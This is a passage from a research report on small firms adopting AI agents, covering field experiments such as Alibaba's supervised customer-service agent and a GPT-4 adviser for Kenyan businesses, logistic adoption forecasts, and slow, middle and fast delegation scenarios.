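The test is good evidence against a large shift to agents that run day and night, but much weaker evidence about the delegation a small firm would want. If the kitchen firm's agent chased late payers every Monday morning without asking anyone, its token use would look just like that of an employee using AI at a desk.

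## Field experiments on adoption

OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters adopted Codex during a training campaign, but Codex was also improving in those months, and usage records cannot separate the two causes. Researchers could isolate the effect of training with a randomised trial, in which they randomly choose who gets it. Both groups would have the same improving product, so any difference in adoption beyond what chance would produce would come from the training.

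Few trials involve businesses like the kitchen firm. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the firms willing to run field experiments tend to be large and well resourced, which leaves smaller workplaces unstudied. Many trials also take place in firms that have already chosen a tool. They show how the tool affects workers or customers, which influences whether firms keep it, but they don't show why firms adopt it.

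### Showing firms where AI fits

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 high-growth startups. Every startup received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to use them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other startups, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more workers than the others did. Both groups had the tools and the training, so neither price nor technical skill can explain the difference.

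The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $20,000 each. If the cases raise those ten to $46,100 each and do nothing for the other 90, the group's total revenue is 1.9 times as high.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes how a field services startup in the trial rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as a chain of AI modules. The kitchen firm could use much the same system. But a kitchen fitter with a full order book may not be looking for ways to grow, as a startup's founders are.

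General information about AI is cheaper to provide than detailed cases, but its effects are less consistent. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff told randomly chosen German firms about documented productivity gains from AI and adoption rates in their industry. The firms came to think more highly of AI's potential, though they were no more certain about it. A year later, AI adoption was more likely where the person who received the information had a lot of decision-making authority. In a small firm that person is usually the owner, so information may increase adoption more there than in a large company where it reaches a middle manager.

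In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave half of about 3,000 Italian firms accurate figures on how many competitors used AI and robots. Most firms had guessed too low. The figures raised firms' plans to adopt robots but had no significant effect on their plans to adopt AI. In a later trial with 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries, information about other firms did motivate AI investment, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, but less so when those other firms were abroad.

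### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food shops. Half could use WhatsApp to ask questions of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each one with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, so that both groups got help and had a similar incentive to report good results. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

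On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16. That range includes gains as large as business training usually brings, and the adviser cost only a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds for most training. The range excludes anything close to the 0.5 standard deviations that other researchers had found for AI help with writing and customer support.

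The average effect combined a loss for some owners with a gain for others. Among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, the adviser reduced performance by 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to nearly 10% of revenue or profit. Among the stronger half, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%. The evidence for the gain is weaker because its plausible range just includes zero. But the difference between the two halves was statistically significant, and the researchers had committed to this comparison in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely.

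*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* attributes weaker owners' worse results to which suggestions they acted on, since weaker and stronger owners asked much the same questions and got much the same advice. For example, an owner short of customers might be advised to cut prices, advertise or contact past buyers. Any of these can be sensible, and choosing between them takes knowledge of the business. An early draft of the paper had instead suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems.

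Today's models give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the owner still chooses which advice to follow. An agent could make a poor choice more harmful because it can change every price on the website that afternoon, while an owner with a list of suggestions might never make the change. Weak firms may be at less risk when agents do routine work, such as matching payments to invoices, because it requires less judgement. If agents help some firms and harm others, owners who ask around before adopting will hear conflicting reports.

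### Time saved on email

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, meeting and document software. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave it to a random half of 7,137 workers for six months. Those workers spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of nearly 12. Neither their time in meetings nor the number of documents they completed changed significantly.

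Many of the workers rarely opened Copilot. The study's estimates imply that a licence raised the share of workers who used it in at least half the weeks by about 36 percentage points. If these additional regular users account for all the time saved, each saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. Occasional users probably saved a little time as well, which would make 3.6 hours an overestimate.

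Dillon and colleagues suggest that email habits changed because each worker can handle her own inbox as she likes, while shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement. Only 12% of the median worker's close colleagues also had Copilot. Workers who had more colleagues with Copilot did not change their habits significantly more, but even on their teams only 37% of colleagues had it on average. A ten-person firm could give everyone a tool and change its meetings on the same day, an advantage this trial could not measure.

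The share of weeks in which workers used Copilot ranged from 6.3% at the firm with the lowest use to 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm people worked for explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents and 4.5% for their industry. Management and training are plausible reasons for the differences between firms, but the trial cannot show what caused them because it randomised workers within each firm. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

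### Supervising an agent at Alibaba

Copilot mostly helped people with work they were still doing themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that did the work while a person watched over it. In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao to supervise the agent, which handled standard requests by chat. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

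Only 5.8% of chats were simple enough for the agent. Those chats were 16.8% shorter on average for workers with the agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Ratings for the remaining chats, which people handled without the agent, rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

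People had to take over 65% of the chats that the agent started. The table compares the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled alone.

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
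| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The agent saved time only on the chats it finished alone. The others took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. When workers took over after a customer had become frustrated, they replied more slowly and wrote less than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as beyond saving, and conclude that people need to step in earlier.

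These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results because Alibaba did not randomise what happened in each chat. The bottom row contains only customers who had become unhappy, while the matched human-handled chats include some that went smoothly, so part of the gap in ratings would appear even if the agent were as good as a person. The agent is also more than two years old, and a current one would probably need human help less often.

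Alibaba gave the agent to all its customer service workers the day after the trial ended. It had done the same with an AI assistant in February 2024, after the four-week trial of 5,940 new staff described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). A company of that size can measure a tool's effects in weeks and then deploy it to tens of thousands of workers.

The kitchen firm has too few customers to run such a trial, but a supplier could run one across many small clients. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes such a trial on 100 shopping sites from May to September 2026. Most sites showed a sales agent to a random 80% of visitors and no agent to the rest. Pooled results would show the average gain, but a shop owner's own gain would depend on what she does now. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found that the effect of generative AI on sales at a large online retailer ranged from no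 detectable increase to 16.3%, depending on how much it added to the retailer's existing practice. A shop where nobody answers questions in the evening may therefore gain more than one with a night shift.

### Piece rates and management

Workers can block a technology that would profit their employer. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues gave 35 football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new cutting die that wasted less artificial leather (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). It would have paid for itself quickly at almost any of them, but after 15 months only five were using it. Most firms paid cutters by the piece, and the die slowed them down at first. The cutters stood to lose earnings while the owner kept the savings, so some told the owner the die was no good.

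At randomly chosen firms, the researchers then offered one cutter and one printer about a month's pay if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Adoption rose significantly at those firms. Only a few dozen firms took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a bonus that was tiny compared with the possible savings changed some owners' decisions.

A bookkeeper who charges by the hour is in a similar position if the kitchen firm's owner asks her to test an agent, because every hour it saves comes off her bill. She is also best placed to report that it makes mistakes. A fixed monthly fee would let her keep some of the time saved. The Taobao workers also had a weak incentive, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus on ordinary chats but apparently only a flat rate on those simple enough for the agent. Pay cannot explain why they tried less hard with unhappy customers than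 with technical problems, because it was the same for both.

Management advice can work too, but it costs much more. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) provided free consultants to textile firms near Mumbai. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial, then four more months at a randomly chosen group, helping managers to record defects, track stock and maintain machines on a schedule. Productivity in that group rose by 17% within a year relative to the other plants. Many owners had not known about these practices or had doubted they would be profitable. When the researchers returned eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, in part because managers had left.

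The textile firms had about 270 employees on average, far more than the small firms in this forecast. But an agent would rely on the same practices that the textile firms lacked. For example, an agent cannot reorder kitchen hinges for a firm that keeps no record of its stock. The owner may need help with the records before she needs an agent.

### Vouchers, training and advice for small firms

Governments have tried to provide that kind of help, but small firms have often shown little interest. In *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*, Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha report on Grow with AI, a trial with London shops and hospitality businesses. The trial offered some firms events, offered others a caseworker and a voucher, and gave a control group only written information. Firms offered events or casework did more towards adopting AI than the control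 group, but too few firms took part for a reliable estimate.

By the end, firms in all three groups understood the costs and benefits of AI better and had a lower opinion of it. Interviews suggested that the products were less ready to use than the organisers had expected. Better information can therefore reduce adoption if owners conclude from it that a product isn't worth the trouble.

Lower prices alone have also failed to attract many firms. Britain's Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small firms approved software at half price. The government scrapped it after spending barely 7% of its budget of nearly £300 million, according to ITIF's *Canada Can’t Subsidize Its Way to AI Adoption*. ITIF, an American think tank, blames the lack of demonstrations and guidance for each industry. South Korea's vouchers did better. The OECD's *Korea’s AI Voucher Programme* reports more than 1,000 projects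 since 2020 and cites evaluations that found gains in sales and employment. But firms that apply for a voucher may already be planning to expand, so these gains are weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

A British trial now under way should help to separate the effect of price on adoption from that of know-how. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, describes half-day workshops for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms in December 2025. About 200 firms were to get only the workshop, 50 were also to get a year's free use of a paid AI tool, and another 50 were to get the workshop, the tool and nine months of free consulting. The researchers plan to follow the firms for a year.

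Groups of 50 can reveal only large effects. If 40% of the workshop-only firms adopt AI, about 62% of the firms with a free tool would have to adopt it for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the added effect of consulting would require a gap of about 27 percentage points between firms with the tool and consulting and firms with the tool alone. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) describes a Czech trial of AI workshops with similar limits. In that trial, 307 firms expressed interest, but only 168 were randomly assigned, in three groups of 56. A larger World Bank trial, with more than 200 firms in each of Bulgaria, Poland and Slovakia, compares a €2,000 voucher for digital tools with the same voucher plus technical advice, though the tools are not specifically AI.

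### Barriers that nobody has tested for agents

Of the barriers in these trials, the best evidence that intervention helps is for not knowing where to use AI, at least in startups. Interventions on incentives and management worked in factories with older techniques, and there is no strong reason to think that offices differ. None of the trials tested whether small firms would delegate more work to agents if checking it took less time, if someone else paid for mistakes, or if the agent could reach all the firm's records. Johnston and colleagues suspected that checking and access to files mattered, but they based this only on comparisons between groups of Codex users.

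The Alibaba trial suggests that the timing of human checks affects the results, but every worker with the agent had to supervise it, so the trial cannot show what would happen with less supervision. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, registered for February 2026, compares ways of designing and governing agents, also inside one large company.

A supplier of accounting software could run the missing trial. It might offer a built-in agent to 3,000 small customers, split at random into three equal groups. The first group would get the agent alone, the second would also get an accountant to review the agent's entries for three months, and the third would also get the supplier's promise to cover losses from the agent's errors. After six months, the supplier could count the firms in each group that let the agent complete ordinary cases without approval. If 5% did so with the agent alone,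 the trial would have a good chance of detecting a rise to about 8% in either of the other groups. The supplier should also count the agent's errors, because owners whose losses are covered have less reason to look for mistakes.

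## Forecasts for small firms

About a quarter of American employers now use AI of some kind. Probably between 1.6% and 6% of small firms use an agent, and fewer still let one finish ordinary work without approval. Nobody has measured that last share over time, so its growth rate is unknown. Forecasters have to start with the growth rate of AI use in general, then adjust for how agents differ from chatbots and how long owners take to stop checking agents' work.

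### The growth of AI use of any kind

Two readings and an assumed ceiling are enough to estimate the slope of a logistic curve. In the ONS survey, the share of British firms with ten or more employees that use AI (S) rose from about 12% to 35% in 2.75 years. With a ceiling of 100%, ln(S/(1 − S)) rose from −1.99 to −0.62. Dividing the increase of 1.37 by 2.75 gives a slope of 0.50 per year.

The table repeats the calculation for five other series. Gondauri and Batiashvili report the figures for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Wheat and colleagues report the figures for American small-business payments. The Census Bureau's figures cover American employers. The British Chambers of Commerce surveys mostly small and medium-sized firms, and its results appear in IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The last row uses the annual reports that Yu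 and colleagues scored, and includes only large companies that use AI in production or have integrated it deeply.

| Series | Rise | Slope, 100% ceiling | Slope, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| British firms, 10 or more employees, 2023–2026 | 12% to 35% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Firms in OECD countries, 2023–2025 | 8.7% to 20.2% | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| US small businesses that ever paid for AI, 2024–2025 | 11.6% to 17.7% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
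| US employers, December 2025 to November 2026 | 18% to 25% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| British Chambers of Commerce, 2023–2026 | 23% to 54% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| S&P 500 companies, serious use, 2022–2025 | 5% to 21% | 0.54 | 0.59 |

With a 100% ceiling, every series gives a slope close to 0.5, although they measure different things. But adoption has grown at that rate only since ChatGPT's release. AI use among EU firms rose from 7.7% in 2021, before the release, to 20.0% in 2025, a slope of 0.27. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, cites a German survey in which AI use among small and medium-sized firms rose from 4% in 2016–2018 to 20% in 2022–2024, a slope of 0.30.

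Growth may be speeding up again. The British Chambers' yearly figures imply slopes of 0.11, 0.48 and then 0.78. However, if the previous survey was about as large as the latest, which had nearly 700 firms (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026, *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*), chance alone could move the last slope by about 0.2 either way. National statistics for the past year give slopes of about 0.5 in Germany and Latvia and 0.7 in Finland. Large American firms are also adopting AI faster than the average. In the Census figures that Willison charted, use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, a slope of about 0.7.

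At a slope of 0.5, going from 25% to 50% of firms takes 2.2 years, so half of American employers would use AI by early 2029. If at most 60% of firms ever adopt AI and the slope is 0.6, the same rise takes 3.2 years and ends in early 2030. That ceiling already looks low for firms with ten or more employees, since 55% of them in Finland use AI, but it is more plausible for the smallest firms.

A slope of 0.5 is about the same as Griliches's figure for hybrid corn in Alabama, and half his figure for Iowa. It is fast for an office technology. Dates that Wheat and colleagues cite imply slopes of about 0.1 for personal computers at work and 0.36 for the internet, though those series count people rather than firms. American hospitals adopted electronic records at a slope of 0.70, helped by a large subsidy. Individual trades may be adopting agents faster than the country as a whole, as some of Griliches's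 districts did with corn.

### From AI use to agent use

The best starting figure for agents is the 1.1% of British firms that used them in the DSIT survey, around April 2025. Projecting that figure forward takes four assumptions:

- The 1.1% is correct, although it comes from only 59 firms.
- It also applies to firms with fewer than 50 employees, although the survey left out those with fewer than five and included large ones.
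- Every firm could eventually use an agent, so the ceiling is 100%.
- The slope stays constant, at either 0.5 or 1.0 per year.

The slope is the hardest of these to justify. McKinsey's surveys imply a slope of about 0.6 for large organisations and zero for smaller ones. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew fivefold in six months, which would be a slope of more than 3, but they are individual users of one product. The slope would be 0.5 if agents spread among small firms as fast as AI in general has, and 1.0 if they spread as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa.

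The table also shows what happens if we start instead from either end of the range for late 2026.

| Share of small firms using agents at the start | Slope | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1.1% in April 2025 | 0.5 | late 2029 | spring 2034 |
| 1.1% in April 2025 | 1.0 | mid-2027 | late 2029 |
| 1.6% in December 2026 | 0.5 | autumn 2030 | early 2035 |
| 1.6% in December 2026 | 1.0 | late 2028 | early 2031 |
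| 6% in December 2026 | 0.5 | early 2028 | mid-2032 |
| 6% in December 2026 | 1.0 | mid-2027 | autumn 2029 |

While adoption is low, doubling the starting figure brings every later date forward by about 1.4 years at a slope of 0.5, and by 0.7 years at a slope of 1.0. Doubling the slope from 0.5 to 1.0 has a larger effect, bringing the 50% date forward by 4.5 years when the starting figure is 1.1%. The right slope cannot be determined from present data, because the two curves that start in April 2025 reach 2.5% and 5.7% in December 2026, and both figures are within the range.

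Every firm with an agent also uses AI, so the faster curve cannot rise above the share of firms using AI. If AI use keeps growing at 0.5, nearly 60% of firms will use AI in late 2029. For half of all firms to have an agent by then, more than four in five of the firms using AI would need one.

These dates are for any use of an agent, including a pilot. Delegation will come later.

### What could bend the curve

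So far, most small firms have used agents only if their owners chose to try one, but an accounting software company can switch one on for all its customers in an update. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) quotes a forecast by the research company Gartner that 40% of business applications would contain task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. That would be a log-odds slope of at least 2.5 per year for availability, about five times the usual slope for AI adoption.

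If 30% of small firms use software packages whose suppliers switch on an agent in the same year, and 40% of those firms give it some real work, agent use could jump from 3% to as much as 15% within the year. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.5, the same rise would take three and a half years. If one in ten of the new users also lets the agent finish ordinary cases unapproved, the share of firms delegating in this way rises by only 1.2 percentage points. Much would depend on the supplier's default settings, because if the agent books entries unless the owner objects, she could approve them through inattention.

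This route suits firms like the kitchen fitter. The ONS found that construction firms tend to buy AI as external software or a ready-made service, while manufacturers and shops most often use free tools. In the DSIT survey, 59% of firms planning to invest in AI intended to embed it in tools they already had.

Firms founded around agents could also raise the share of small firms using them. If one small firm in ten were replaced by a new one each year, and 30% of the new firms used agents from the start, compared with 3% of the old ones, turnover would add 2.7 points a year. That is more than the 1.5 points that a slope of 0.5 adds at 3% adoption. Payment records show no such effect yet for AI in general. Of the American small businesses founded in 2025, 6.5% paid for AI from the start, whereas 17.7% of all small businesses had paid for it at some point by that December.

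Higher prices would slow adoption most in the smallest firms. The five-worker firm in the earlier example gained only $180 a year from its agent, so raising the subscription from $20 to $35 a month would eliminate the gain.

Failed projects are a more immediate problem. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, interviewed large companies about their agents. Salesforce, which sells agents, had started hundreds for its own use before cutting back to a few. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan began with only the invoices for one product line. Its agents processed about $500 million in invoices in six months, and the company plans to extend the system.

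A large company can keep trying agents after a bad first year, but a small-firm owner who loses two weekends to an agent that never worked may not try another for a long time. If an additional 20% of users gave up each year, beyond those who already do, agent use would reach 10% in early 2033 instead of late 2029 and would level off at 60%. This assumes that use starts at 1.1% in April 2025 and grows with a slope of 0.5. Firms seem to find agents harder to adopt than chatbots. In the DSIT survey, 32% expected or met significant barriers to implementing agents, compared with 18% for tools that process and write text.

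### The case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for slow change. It was written by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates agents. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. In their account, researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and firms adopt the products, and these steps happen at different speeds. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a further step in their account, in which organisations, laws and norms change to suit the products.

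Much of the argument about small firms concerns reliability. Narayanan (2026) reports tests of models that three leading companies released over roughly two years in *What will be left for us to work on?* The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. His team measured whether an agent gives consistent results, still works despite small changes in its surroundings, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can undo.

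Consistency matters most for delegation. Suppose the kitchen firm receives 100 invoices a month and its agent books 95 correctly. If the five errors always come from the same two suppliers, the owner can handle those suppliers herself and leave the rest to the agent. If the errors could be anywhere, she has to check all 100. The agent is 95% accurate in both cases, and Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

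He also argues that the task an agent speeds up is often a small part of the job. In software engineering, he puts writing and debugging code at perhaps a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what is released. Even if agents did the coding instantly, an engineer's output would rise by only half unless the other work became faster too.

Narayanan thinks removing the barriers might take "a couple of decades", even though he believes today's models could already do a great deal of economically valuable work. Besides reliability, the barriers he lists are connecting models to existing systems, giving them professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and changing regulations. *The Integrator Advantage* similarly concludes that the bottleneck for smaller companies is often fitting a model safely into the work rather than getting access to one.

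Many people can use a technology without using it much. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that roughly 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

Critics accept parts of this argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind capability and that diffusion is slow where safety is critical, but argues that the essay still understates AI's impact. A stronger reply is that the historical comparisons may not hold, because a good enough agent might redesign the office itself, which electric motors could not do for the factory.

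### The case for a few years

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's contribution to research accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, in 2027 a company would rather keep its AI systems for research than a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

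Their forecast is about capability, so applying it to a kitchen firm takes another step. If agents can do any office task, they can also do the work of introducing agents. An agent could clean up the customer list, connect the bank feed, write its own instructions, and suggest which job to take over next. The blogger theahura makes the general version of this argument in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), and has yet to hear a reason why AI could not learn any given human task, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing the task and train the next model on the recordings.

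The threshold models described earlier show how fast set-up costs would have to fall. If firm sizes are as unequal as in the reaper example, a slope of 0.5 means that the minimum firm size at which an agent is profitable halves every 17 months, or every eight months with a slope of 1.0. An agent that did most of its own set-up could plausibly lower the minimum that fast for a while.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated their slow view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. They also doubt that AI is close to replacing researchers. When they had leading agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan cites clinical trials as a barrier that no laboratory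 can remove, because they can take 10 to 15 years however clever the drug's designer is.

Testing a bookkeeping agent does not require anything as slow as a clinical trial. The kitchen firm's owner could have an agent redo last year's books in an evening and compare the result with her accountant's final version, which would give her a year's evidence. But she would have to make time for the test, and however good the agent was, she would still have to give it access to her bank account and remain responsible to the tax authority. Agents may therefore remove most of the effort of getting started while leaving the decision to stop checking their work much as it is now.

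Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, because the two views rest on different assumptions about how the world works. A forecast for small firms avoids some of this difficulty, because the AI Futures Project could be right about capability in 2027 while most kitchen fitters still approve every payment in 2030.

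AI researchers also expect the full automation of labour to come well after machines can do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, because a survey one year earlier put full automation at 2164, and changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

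### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasters have recently been much too cautious about what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. They reached 94% in September. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

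Forecasts of AI's effect on work were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. At a slope of 0.5, their forecast was about nine months behind, whereas Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years behind. Todd joined the forecasting panel only in August 2025, so part of the error on work tasks may have come from misjudging how much people already used AI. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

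The record is therefore a good reason to take short-term forecasts of capability seriously, but a much weaker reason to assume that adoption will beat expectations by as much as capability has. Revenue is harder to interpret because it depends on both capability and adoption, though most of it comes from a few very heavy users.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made few changes. Even their most aggressive model at that point gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's report in November. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a group that was so surprised within three months could be surprised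 again, in either direction.

Firms are better at predicting their use of AI over the next six months than over the next few years. In late April 2026, 23.0% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to Yu and colleagues. The Census figure at the start of November was 25.0%, slightly higher than they had expected. Longer-term plans are less informative. In the DSIT survey, 80% of British firms neither used AI nor planned to, so if none changed their minds, use could not exceed about 20%. A year later, the ONS figure for firms with fewer than ten employees was already 28%, although its broader list of technologies accounts for some of the difference.

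Large companies have much bolder plans for agents. Lazzaro cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of business leaders expected to redesign nearly half of their processes around agents within four years. Only 16% said they were prepared.

### Slow, middle and fast scenarios

The scenarios below cover firms with fewer than 50 employees in countries like Britain and the United States, and count each firm once. Agent use follows a logistic curve. After a delay, some of the firms that use agents delegate recurring work to them.

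| Assumption | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firms using agents, December 2026 | 1.6% | 3% | 6% |
| Slope per year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ceiling for agent use | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Delay between first use and delegation | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Share of users that delegate | one-third | one-half | three-quarters |

The slow forecast puts the ceiling on adoption close to 41%, the share of small European firms that use resource-planning software after three decades. The fast forecast sets its ceiling by assuming that almost any firm that sends invoices will find a use for an agent. In the middle forecast, adoption rises at the same rate as electronic records did in American hospitals under the government subsidy, with cheap built-in agents encouraging adoption in place of the subsidy.

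The last two rows have the least evidence behind them. Bharier and colleagues found that over half of small and medium-sized British firms used AI, but only about one in ten had a system tailored to its operations. That is fewer than one in five of the firms using AI, so even the slow scenario's one-third may be too high. However, a tailored system takes far more effort than letting a built-in agent send reminders.

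| End of year | Slow: use | Slow: delegate | Middle: use | Middle: delegate | Fast: use | Fast: delegate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.8% | 6% | 2.8% |
| 2027 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 7% |
| 2028 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 11% | 2.9% | 31% | 16% |
| 2030 | 9% | 1.4% | 28% | 9% | 72% | 47% |
| 2035 | 32% | 8% | 58% | 28% | 90% | 67% |

One small firm in ten delegates recurring work to AI agents by spring 2028 in the fast scenario, by early 2031 in the middle one and by mid-2037 in the slow one. If general AI use continues to grow at a slope of 0.5, about 72% of firms will use any AI at the end of 2030. The fast scenario would then require every one of those firms to have an agent by that date, unless AI use itself grows faster.

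A reasonable judgement, made without a formula, is a 50% chance that the outcome will be nearest the middle scenario and a 25% chance for each of the others. The slow scenario gets as much as 25% because McKinsey found no growth among smaller organisations in a year when agents improved enormously. The fast scenario gets as much because suppliers can switch on agents for many firms at once, and because people who bet against rapid AI progress have often lost. The weighted average forecast for delegation at the end of 2030 is about 17%, nearly twice the middle scenario's figure. Most of that average comes from the fast scenario, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely outcome would be unprepared for much of what could happen.

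### Telling the scenarios apart by 2028

A good survey at the end of 2027 could largely distinguish between the three scenarios, in which about 3%, 6% or 15% of small firms would be using agents. A random sample of 3,500 small firms would measure that share to within about one percentage point. The survey would have to describe what an agent does, because many owners do not know the word, and ask which tasks the agent finishes without approval.

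The results would also have to be published quickly. DSIT finished its interviews in May 2025 and published its report in 2026. In the fast scenario, a survey conducted in December 2027 and published nine months later would show 15% when the true share had reached 26%. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators in real time if AI is advancing fast, because yearly assessments would come too late.

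Accounting software suppliers could provide the best ongoing measure, the share of their small customers whose agent books entries or sends reminders without a person's approval. They could also report how many of those customers still use the agent this way a year later. If many had stopped, that would favour the slow scenario even if new users kept arriving.

Two other measurements would help settle the dispute over speed. If Narayanan's team repeats its tests in 2028 and finds that reliability has caught up with accuracy, one of the main reasons to expect a long delay will no longer hold. Installers and accountants could also record how long it takes to get an agent working in a ten-person firm. If that time falls from days to minutes while delegation stays near 1%, the remaining obstacle is probably responsibility for mistakes, and even faster set-up will do little more to increase delegation.

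All three curves will still be rising in 2028, so it will not be possible to tell the ceiling from these figures by then. The figures may also fit none of the scenarios. For example, if suppliers switch on agents widely but owners keep approving every entry, use could follow the fast curve while delegation follows the slow one.

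## What slow or uneven uptake does to warning signs

The number of AI agent failures that come to light depends on how widely firms use agents as well as on how dangerous agents are. If few small firms delegate work to them, a year without a serious failure may mean only that there were few chances for one, so slow adoption can hide a risk for years. Uneven adoption can make agents look safer or more dangerous than they would be in an ordinary shop.

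### Rare failures among few users

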